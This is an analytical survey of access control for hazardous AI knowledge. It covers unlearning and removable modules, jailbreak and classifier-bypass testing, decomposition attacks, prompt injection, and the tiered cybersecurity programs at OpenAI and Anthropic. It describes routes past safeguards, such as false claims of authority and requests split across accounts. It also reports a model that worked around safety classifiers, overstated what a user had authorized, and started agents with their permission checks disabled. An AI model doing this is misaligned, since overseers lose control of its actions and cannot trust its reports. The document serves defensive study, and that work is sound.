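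1. Count how often the router sends hazardous text and general text to each expert. In every layer, copy the eight experts that hazardous text uses most in comparison with general text. Add the copies as new experts and weaken the originals.
2. Train further on both kinds of text. Hazardous text adjusts only the new experts. General text adjusts only the old ones, with the new ones switched off. Additional penalties teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text elsewhere.
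3. Delete the new experts and apply RMU to what remains. This gives a public model.
4. To produce assistants, reattach the new experts and train the complete model to follow instructions. Authorized users get this version. Delete the experts again for the public version.

Jin and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. The table shows the percentage of biology questions answered correctly. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material removed.

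| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| RMU alone | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| New experts deleted, RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning with the new experts attached, which are then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

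Deleting the experts left most of the knowledge in place, and RMU removed much of what remained. But the new experts do hold relevant knowledge, since reattaching them to the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. In Intern-S2, deleting the same number of randomly chosen old experts barely changed the score. Authorized users do not always regain all of the knowledge. The complete version of Intern-S2 scored only 61.9% before fine-tuning and 78.6% afterwards.

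Jin and colleagues emphasize that fine-tuning raised REX's score on Qwen3.5 only to 42.8%. That figure applies when the developer does the fine-tuning, because the new experts are then present to absorb whatever hazardous knowledge returns. Someone who downloads the public model does not have those experts, so the closest test of their situation is the fine-tuning without the experts, after which Qwen3.5 scored 63.0%, about the same as before RMU. The instructions in that test excluded biology, so an attacker who trained the model on virology papers would probably recover more.

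The results for cybersecurity were better. Qwen3.5's score on those questions fell from 57.6% to 28.2% and rose to 35.9% after fine-tuning without the new experts.

The public models also lost legitimate knowledge. After the biology removal, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on the biology and health subjects in MMLU, compared with 85.8% when the researchers used RMU alone. A medical student using the public version would therefore get worse answers to ordinary questions.

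### Adapters and adjustable rank

A developer can also train a general model first and add restricted knowledge afterwards in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the server loads only for authorized users. The usual type, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, so the adapter contains only 16,000. A user without the adapter still gets *W* and any knowledge it already contains.

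Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with adapters of this kind, trained on top of a model that had never seen the restricted subjects. The adapters did about as well as GRAM at every size and resisted fine-tuning equally well. They did worse when the researchers switched on several at once, and they were no better than filtering when half the labels were missing. An adapter is therefore a credible, simpler alternative for a user who needs only one subject. However, the experiment favored adapters because each had only a small amount of text to learn.

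*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes LOCKET, a system that protects personal data in an organization's documents by using a secret key to choose between adapters. One adapter is trained on the original documents, and another is trained on copies with names, addresses and similar details masked. The organization's key is a single special token at the start of the prompt. A small network uses the model's activation at that position to select an adapter, and the system deletes the key before the model writes its answer. Requests with a missing or wrong key go to the adapter trained on masked text.

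The key comes first, and a language model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so nothing a user types later can affect the selector's choice of adapter. This protection against a common attack comes from the network's design and needs no special training, unlike SudoLM's key. Shaaban and Elmahallawy report that the selector chose the right adapter every time in their tests on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. If someone steals a key, the organization can replace it and retrain only the selector. Until then, the thief gets the unmasked answers. The system does not address misuse by authorized staff.

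A short lookup in ordinary code could choose the adapter just as well, without a learned component that someone has to test. More importantly, switching adapters removes only what the adapter added. This works for a company's private emails, which are normally absent from a base model's training data. Knowledge about viruses is usually in the base model already, so adapters can restrict it only if the developer filtered the base model first.

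Least-privilege networks instead take something away from the weights for each request. *No More, No Less* rewrites a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces in a fixed order and uses only the first *g* of them:

*W*(*g*) = *b*₁*a*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*_g*a*_g.

Here *b*ᵢ is a column of numbers and *a*ᵢ is a row. Using fewer pieces lowers the rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent directions its output can take. For example, a matrix that multiplies the first of two inputs by 3 and leaves the second unchanged turns (2, 5) into (6, 5). With only its first piece, the result is (6, 0), and later layers cannot recover the second input.

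One component collects information about the request, such as the user's role or the model's uncertainty. Another chooses *g*, and a third applies it. In every training step, the researchers train the model at full rank and at a randomly chosen lower rank to keep it usable at low settings.

Lowering the rank everywhere reduces a model's general capacity rather than removing its knowledge of a particular subject. A one-billion-parameter model still solved easy bracket-matching puzzles at moderate ranks but failed more of the hard ones. The efficient policy in these tests started at a low rank and raised it when the model was uncertain. This saves capacity on easy questions, but for restricted knowledge the user's credential would have to set a maximum rank. Otherwise, an unauthorized user could get more capability by asking a difficult question.

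To target particular subjects, the researchers lowered the rank only in selected layers of a model with half a billion parameters. They found combinations that reduced its scores in chemistry, or in both chemistry and biology, with little effect on other subjects. This separation is much less direct than GRAM's, because the training did not force chemistry knowledge into the parts that were removed. The researchers warn that persistent prompting or fine-tuning may recover the suppressed abilities. The full weights also remain on the server, so anyone who stole them could use the highest setting.

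### From loss on text to harmful ability

Most of these experiments measure how well a model predicts text, but access control is meant to stop users from doing harm. Average loss is an uncertain guide to whether it does, because a dangerous procedure may depend on very few tokens. Suppose a model gives each correct token in a 100-token passage a probability of 20%, and one token names the critical ingredient. If removing a module cuts only that token's probability, to 0.2%, the average loss rises by ln(100) / 100 = 0.046. The loss rises by the same amount if every token's probability falls from 20% to 19.1%, which leaves the ingredient almost as easy to obtain as before.

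Roland and colleagues examined individual sentences to see which case applied. In a sentence about nuclear physics, switching off the module mainly raised the loss on words such as "fission" and "scission" and hardly changed it on ordinary words. Shilov and colleagues found higher losses across many biology tokens, not just a few extreme ones. Both results suggest that the models lost real subject knowledge. They don't show whether the affected tokens are the ones an attacker would need, and no one knows how a compute ratio of 0.6 translates into help with a weapon.

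WMDP is a closer test because its questions concern hazardous subjects. It was not an option for Shilov and colleagues, whose models were too small to give meaningful results. Jin and colleagues tested large enough models, but recognizing the right answer among four differs from planning an experiment or finding out why it failed. None of these experiments ran a more direct test, which would compare how people or AI agents do the same long task when using the model with the module on, the model with the module off, or a filtered model.

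The match with filtering is still useful evidence, because if GRAM and a filtered model have nearly the same loss on a subject and recover at the same speed, they probably offer an attacker similar help. The comparison doesn't measure how much help the filtered model itself offers.

### Rebuilding the missing knowledge

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, distinguish knowledge, such as a specific fact, from a capability, which combines many pieces of knowledge. They argue that removing every document about exploits may not remove the capability to write one, because a model may be able to reconstruct it from ordinary programming concepts, but they do not measure how often this happens. The argument applies equally to filtered models and models with removable modules, since both keep the general knowledge.

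Loss could easily miss this kind of reconstruction because it measures how well a model predicts the next token immediately, whereas an assistant can reason through many steps before answering. A larger model might therefore fall further behind at predicting the removed text and yet become better at working out what it contained.

Removing neighboring subjects would make the restricted knowledge harder to reconstruct, but it would also weaken the model in those subjects. With the strict Wikipedia filter, the compute ratio for medicine, chemistry and the environment fell to 0.33. Barez and colleagues add that the missing knowledge may be needed for safety. A model without knowledge of security flaws may leave them in the code it writes for an ordinary developer.

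Users can also supply the missing knowledge. A student without access to the virology module could paste in a published paper on how a virus escapes antibodies and ask for an explanation. The core can read scientific English and may be able to apply what the paper describes. Shilov and colleagues note that earlier research found filtered models vulnerable to this, and they expect models trained with gradient masking to be vulnerable too. They recommend using removal as one of several defenses.

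The student still has to find the right paper, though an assistant with web search can do that. A model without the module may also misread the paper or overlook its errors. A provider could require permission for each outside document, as *Chain-of-Authorization* does, but that works best for a company's own files. Text that a user pastes into the prompt has no label, so a classifier would have to recognize it.

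## Tests of whether users can get restricted answers without permission

Commercial services mostly leave restricted knowledge in the model and filter what each user receives. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, for example, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says organizations must apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards. A jailbreak that makes Fable give an answer restricted to Mythos is therefore a form of privilege escalation.

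There are several ways to do this without stealing an account, and each breaks a different assumption behind access control:

| Route | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|
| A false claim of authority | The system knows who is asking |
| A request the classifier misses | The system knows what the user is asking for |
| Decomposition across requests or accounts | Answers that are harmless separately are harmless together |
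| A privileged agent working for an unprivileged user | The holder of the permission is the one asking |

### Claimed and verified authority

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, tested early versions of Anthropic's safeguard classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that falsely claiming a human had reviewed the material could bypass detection entirely. Anthropic has fixed this flaw, but any system that looks for evidence of permission in the conversation can have the same problem, because a user can write exactly the same words as a real reviewer.

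Models vary in how they treat claims of permission. The student defenders in Campbell and colleagues' study got more refusals when they said they had permission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. If a developer makes a model more trusting, it will refuse fewer people who have permission but answer more people who falsely claim it, and making the model less trusting has the opposite effect.

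Suppose that one in 100 people asking a question is malicious. If 60% of the legitimate users mention their profession and 90% of the malicious ones invent one, the malicious share among those who make the claim is

0.9 / (0.9 + 59.4) = 1.5%.

A user who makes the claim is therefore slightly more likely to be malicious. A verified certificate is much more informative. If 1% of all users are malicious, and 60% of legitimate users but only 1% of malicious users hold a certificate, the malicious share among certificate holders is 0.01 / (0.01 + 59.4), or about 0.02%. The certificate is informative because it is hard for the wrong person to get, which is no longer true if the system accepts a typed description of one.

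A credential therefore has to reach the system through a channel the user cannot write to. Developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than a user's message. This helps whoever writes the system prompt, and businesses that build on a provider's model usually write their own. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own website, where it controls the system prompt, safety instructions in the prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Mythos 5.1 was also more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that asked it to assert things it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low.

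Access control is safer when the server sets the classifier from the account's permissions, without passing the decision through the conversation. Writing "I am a certified virologist" in a message then has no effect on the setting.

Without such a check, a provider may be unable to apply a rule that depends on who the user is. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order 18 days later.

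### Requests the classifier fails to recognize

Even if the server has verified the user's identity, it still has to recognize restricted material. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, do this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers write principles describing permitted and forbidden content, use them to generate example conversations, and train classifiers on the examples. In the original system, one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the model's answer. The system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs.

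Government and other testers found ways past this system, partly because neither classifier saw the whole exchange. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor that reads each answer together with the question. Doing this for every conversation was expensive, so they added a cheap first stage called a linear probe. At each token, the probe computes a score from the protected model's own activations *ψ*:

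*z* = *W*ᵀ*ψ* + *b*.

Training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b* so that harmful exchanges score high. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. The system averages scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not cause a block. If the average is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the final score is

0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

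For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −1 give a combined score of 0.65. Combining the scores works better than using either alone because the probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic tested each version by inviting outsiders to look for a single strategy that would get answers to eight questions about such weapons. Language models graded the answers. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave, and as a universal jailbreak if it did so for all eight.

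| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Real traffic refused | Computing cost, relative to 2025 design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

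The last system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability, found in 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours of testing. At the 2025 design's rate, the same number of attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The protected model and some of the questions and rewards also changed between tests. The evidence for the large cost saving is therefore stronger than the evidence for better security.

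Little of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% seems to come from the new architecture, because the version of the 2025 design used for comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The 0.38% and 0.05% figures are also averages over all users. Virologists could meet far more refusals, since Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

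A provider that restricts more subjects should expect more refusals. Fable 5's safeguards covered cybersecurity and nearly all of biology, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is an upper limit and counts sessions rather than single requests, so it is not directly comparable with 0.05%.

A successful bypass may give an attacker a worse model than an authorized user gets. Cunningham and colleagues applied two bypass techniques to Claude Opus 4 and tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions on which guessing scores 25%. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one technique and 49% with the other. The researchers were worried by this difference because it suggests that attackers could find techniques that weaken the model less.

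SC Media reported Anthropic's results from testing its hacking safeguards with an automated attacker. The attacker had up to 400 turns per task and could go back and try again whenever the safeguards blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against the older Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no success on more realistic ones. In a public bounty program, about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks and no universal jailbreak.

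Much of this protection may come from the outer classifiers. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a software agent without them, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, according to its *System Card* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, completed only 2.0% of advanced hacking requests with its outer safeguards off in the test described earlier. Bypassing the classifiers would therefore help an attacker much more on some models than on others.

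### Expert effort and the price of a bypass

Professional testers have been more successful than bounty hunters. In December 2025, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, had broken the safeguards of every leading model it tested. The time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. The institute also reported a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. In May 2026, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) described the team getting hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

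These hours seem to conflict with the 1,700 hours of bounty work that produced no universal jailbreak, but the two groups had different skills and information. Anthropic gave the government testers unprotected versions of its models, documents about the safeguards and live classifier scores. An outsider without these would probably need longer. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A bounty program's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore evidence about its participants, but a poor guide to what a specialist team could do.

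Protection also depends heavily on where a developer puts its effort. Davies found that biological misuse took 5 hours to unlock, while other harmful content took 10 minutes. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks, so developers can't expect more capable models to become secure on their own.

In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably getting help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. The $14,000 figure is a lower limit from one set of attacks, so the true cost could be much higher, or lower for someone with a better method.

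The time and money spent finding a bypass don't measure how much an attacker gains from it. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. This was privilege escalation, because Fable's classifiers should have stopped it. But when Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

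Anthropic has since proposed rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4 using four factors:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of task it works for;
- how much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack;
- how easily others could find the technique.

If the first factor is zero, the rating is zero. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, would have rated highly in December 2021, before the flaw was public. The same output would now rate zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The rating is a sensible measure of the harm from an escalation, but it depends on knowing what other models can do. It also allows a company to judge how serious a breach was when it wants its model back on the market, which is a reason for outsiders to do the rating.

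### Harmless requests that add up

The bounty tests graded each answer for harmful detail, so an attacker who combined eight harmless answers into one dangerous plan would have scored nothing. Low vulnerability rates in these tests are therefore weak evidence that a model resists this method, called decomposition. Glukhov and colleagues found that decomposition could extract more hazardous biology and chemistry information than a well-known jailbreak.

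Reading the whole exchange helps when the pieces are in one conversation. Cunningham and colleagues observed that requests scattered through a long prompt often became recognizable once the model began to combine them in its answer. Reading the exchange does not help when the user combines the pieces elsewhere. The provider then needs records so it can compare requests over time. Anthropic says it analyzes past use for patterns of misuse, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Fable must let the company keep their data for 30 days. Someone who asks one question every two months could avoid such a comparison unless the provider keeps suspicious requests for longer.

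Suppose an attacker needs answers to 20 questions, and each question has a 5% chance of drawing a reviewer's attention. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If all 20 came from one account, the reviewer can look at the other 19 and may see the plan. If they came from 20 accounts, the chance of a flag is still 64%, but the reviewer sees only one odd question from someone with no history.

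Verified identity helps here even when the questions need no special permission, because it limits how many accounts one person can open and links the requests that person makes. However, the provider must then identify people who ask ordinary questions. Reviewing linked requests will also tend to flag real virologists, who ask many related questions about pathogens for their work. A reviewer could see from a certificate that this pattern is expected, though a malicious certificate holder would benefit from the same assumption.

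### Agents with more access than their users

AI agents make it harder to tell whose permission applies. Suppose a virology institute gives an agent a credential for restricted biology and lets everyone in the building send it tasks. A student without a credential asks the agent about viral surface proteins, and the agent passes the question to the model under its own credential. That credential is valid, so the server returns an answer. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with high access uses that access on behalf of someone who lacks it.

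The usual remedy is to check two sets of permissions and allow only what is in both:

allowed = permissions(agent) ∩ permissions(person who gave the task).

The institute's agent could then answer the virologist but not the student. This requires every program that handles the task to pass along the person's identity. The instruction may also come from someone who was never a user, such as the writer of a web page or email that the agent reads. This is called prompt injection. The UK AI Security Institute and the security company Grey Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in a large exercise of attacks on agents. This count shows that the problem was common, although it doesn't give a success rate. Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on one external test, and Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every test the company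 reports.

An agent can also misstate its own authority. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model occasionally worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it started other agents with permission checks disabled. These events made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, which could still mean nearly 100 cases per million. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task. A permission check should therefore not rely on either the agent's or the user's own account of what the user has approved.

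Providers sometimes deliberately let ordinary customers use a restricted model indirectly, through another product. Mythos 5.1 powers Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Every business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security without the permission needed to use Mythos directly, because the product limits what customers can ask the model to do. The protection therefore depends on how well that limit works.

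### Whether raising the cost is enough

Anthropic accepts that making a model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. It argues that imperfect barriers still help because they make successful attacks harder, further safeguards limit the damage, and the company can use records to find and fix what went wrong. Locks similarly reduce burglary, even though few can stop a skilled burglar with enough time.

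The evidence supports part of this argument. A rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours of expert work should deter most casual misusers, who are not experts. A real attacker could also lose the account after a few suspicious requests, a risk the bounty tests left out because participants had permission to attack the system hundreds of thousands of times.

An attacker pays to find a jailbreak only once. If someone spends $14,000 finding one and 1,000 people use it before the provider fixes it, it costs $14 per user. The speed of the fix therefore matters as much as the difficulty of the attack. Anthropic has promised to monitor reports around the clock and to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak.

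Attackers can also switch to another model, so a $14,000 barrier on one model does little if another with similar abilities costs under $300 to break. The barrier mainly protects abilities that other models lack. The Amazon case shows how small the difference in abilities can be for a particular task, although it may be much larger for the hardest tasks.

The argument is weakest for biological weapons. A group seriously trying to build one could spend $14,000 and a few weeks of expert time, and a single success might be enough. Records prevent harm only if someone notices the pattern in time and can connect the account to a person. In cybersecurity, by contrast, attackers usually need many successes, defenders can fix flaws as they learn of them, and a delay of weeks can help defenders a great deal.

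Anthropic currently makes up for uncertain classifiers by blocking more requests. Fable 5 refuses to help anyone with penetration testing or exploit development, although both are routine professional work. Anthropic says it expects to continue this "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".

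## Access programs for cybersecurity work

OpenAI and Anthropic have both built programs that give approved security professionals help that their public services would refuse. Each company checks an applicant's identity and work before approving an account. Both companies reorganized their programs into several access tiers during 2026.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participating companies, mostly in finance and security. By then, the company had also given GPT-5.4-Cyber, a cybersecurity version of one of its models, to the US and UK government institutes that test AI systems.

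Daybreak, a wider set of security products, followed in May, and OpenAI added two access tiers on August 10, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analyzing malware, investigating break-ins and testing patches. Daybreak Red is for authorized attacks and research on new flaws. At the August launch, Blue removed the outer filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, while Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

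By December the tiers covered many more models. On its current help page, OpenAI lists these settings:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organization has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
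| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

A Blue user of the newest models therefore gets the same safeguards as the general public and must switch to an older model for more help. This affects independent researchers most, because individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users.

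Approval alone changes nothing that a user would notice, because OpenAI leaves the new permissions switched off. For a customer whose own software calls the models through OpenAI's API, switching them on takes two steps:

1. An owner of the approved organization opens a particular project and enables Blue or Red for it. The owner of the project alone cannot do this, and the organization's default project is not eligible.
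2. Each request must use a key from that project, name a model, and set a field called `access_programs.cyber` to `daybreak_blue` or `daybreak_red`. With GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, a request that omits the field gets standard safeguards.

The field does not determine which model handles a request. A request that sets `daybreak_red` but names GPT-6.2 Astra still goes to that model, which refuses less often. In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, an administrator enables access for a user, who then has to turn on a Daybreak switch before sending the request.

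### Anthropic's Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Instead, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

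Anthropic opened the first Cyber Verification Program for other security professionals in April. It covered the less capable Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level of access. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divides blocked requests into prohibited uses and high-risk dual uses. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, stayed blocked for everyone. Anthropic could unblock high-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a flaw, for approved organizations. In a September approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told a customer that it had "adjusted the safeguards" on one account. Any other account the customer's team used needed its own application.

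On October 6, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) merged the two programs into one with three tiers. All three include the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models and differ in their safeguards. The help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, gives the terms:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Penetration testing, exploit development | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques |
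| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations that do offensive testing | Organizations with authority to test such systems |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Applicants for the Defense tier verify their identity or business and describe their work. Red Team applicants must also show that they do offensive testing. A testing firm can provide a recognized accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm with neither can qualify if it is at least a year old, has two certified testers and can supply a recent client reference or a redacted report. Applicants for the Specialized tier must explain what they cannot do in the Red Team tier. The US government takes part in reviewing these applications. Glasswing members moved into the Specialized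 tier.

Anthropic may turn away organizations it cannot identify. It says in the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page that it is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, who might repurpose the capabilities.

Some uses are off limits at every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The last rule will mostly catch careless people, since attackers have no reason to state their intent.

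### One request through every tier

Suppose a scanner reports a flaw in a hospital's file server but doesn't establish whether an attacker could use it. A security engineer asks a model to write an exploit and run it against a test copy of the server. This is called exploit validation, and it helps the hospital decide which flaws to fix first. An intruder planning to attack the hospital could send the same request.

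Neither company has published results for exactly this request, but both have tested similar ones. OpenAI tested advanced hacking requests, as described earlier. Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from the CyScenarioBench benchmark, and *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports the results.

| Tier | What the terms allow | Closest published result |
|---|---|---|
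| OpenAI, no Daybreak | Secure coding and patching | GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% |
| OpenAI, Blue | Assessing the report and testing a patch | GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 2.0% |
| OpenAI, Red | Writing and running the exploit | GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0% |
| Anthropic, no access | Secure coding and patching | Safeguards blocked all 50 tasks |
| Anthropic, Defense | Confirming that the flaw is real | Safeguards blocked 46 tasks |
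| Anthropic, Red Team | Writing and running the exploit | No blocks, and the model completed 34 tasks |
| Anthropic, Specialized | The same for critical systems | None |

The engineer would probably need OpenAI's Red access or Anthropic's Red Team access. OpenAI's August announcement placed exploit validation in Red. The line is less clear at Anthropic, because Defense covers "vulnerability triage and validation" while exploit development belongs to Red Team. An engineer may start by showing that the flaw exists and gradually develop the demonstration into a working exploit, so the safeguards need a cutoff somewhere between the two. They blocked 46 of 50 tasks, which suggests that the cutoff comes early, although the benchmark may contain mostly offensive tasks.

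Opus 5.5 completed no tasks with its outer safeguards in place and 34 with them lifted, the same number as with no safeguards at all. GPT-5.6 Sol still refused nearly everything with its outer safeguards lifted, so OpenAI had to train separate models to help defenders. One of these, GPT-5.5-Cyber, complied with only 57.3% of the requests, and security researchers complained of persistent refusals before OpenAI released its successor. OpenAI now also offers reduced refusals on its newest general models, but its help pages don't list compliance rates for them.

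Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's documentation describes a check that the engineer is allowed to attack this particular server. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm, when they apply, that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI makes users responsible for staying within their authorization. An approved tester's credential would still be valid if they aimed the same exploit at a stranger's server. An attribute-based rule could take the target into account, but the provider would need reliable evidence of who owns it, and a test copy of a server may look like any other machine.

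### Roles, sessions, delegation and records

Both programs resemble role-based access control. In Claude Enterprise, the version for large organizations, an administrator creates a custom role and grants it a tier. OpenAI's business customers can do the same. For software that calls the models directly, the permission belongs to a project at OpenAI or a workspace at Anthropic, so the role effectively attaches to a piece of work.

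This allows a company to follow the principle of least privilege. Anthropic advises giving Specialized access only to people whose work the Red Team tier still blocks, and none to employees who do no security work. On the cheaper Team plan, however, Defense access applies to every user, including those who don't need it, such as accountants. Anthropic also enforces user limits for the two higher tiers. In the API console, every administrator counts toward the limit, and if an organization exceeds it, all its workspaces lose access until the number falls back within the limit.

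OpenAI's switch applies to each request, so an engineer can turn Daybreak on to work on an exploit and leave it off while summarizing emails. If instructions in a malicious email hijack the model during that summary, the request still runs with standard safeguards, which limits the damage. The switch does little against a thief who has taken over the account and can turn it on. Anthropic's help page describes no comparable setting for each request. Users get their tier from their role or workspace, and on individual plans access turns on automatically after approval.

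Both companies restrict delegation, which here means an approved organization passing its access on to someone else. OpenAI forbids customers to build Daybreak access into products for outsiders and directs them to a separate partner program. Anthropic requires another approval for each service or product and distinguishes three cases:

- In a managed service, the approved firm's staff operate the model and give the customer a finished report or patch that they have reviewed. Anthropic accepts applications for these.
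- In a constrained product, the customer uses a tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications with Defense access only.
- Any other product, such as one that lets customers write their own prompts, is not yet eligible.

A penetration-testing firm works for clients, so Red Team access alone does not cover its main business. The extra approval is there because of the confused deputy problem from the previous section. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that the risk is highest when a user can steer the model directly, and much lower when the user can receive only a patch or an alert. That is plausible, but a patch also reveals where the flaw was, and anyone who has not installed it is still vulnerable.

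Anthropic requires participants to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, and by default its staff review suspicious cases that automated systems flag. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't support this human review, so most Bedrock customers cannot join. As an exception, organizations already exempt from data retention for Anthropic's strongest models may use the program internally with no retained data, so some highly trusted customers leave the fewest records for an investigator.

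OpenAI handles data retention separately from Daybreak approval. Customers who use GPT-6 Cyber without ordinary data retention must set up an alternative called Private Safety Processing and send requests from network addresses on an approved list.

### Where the credential acts

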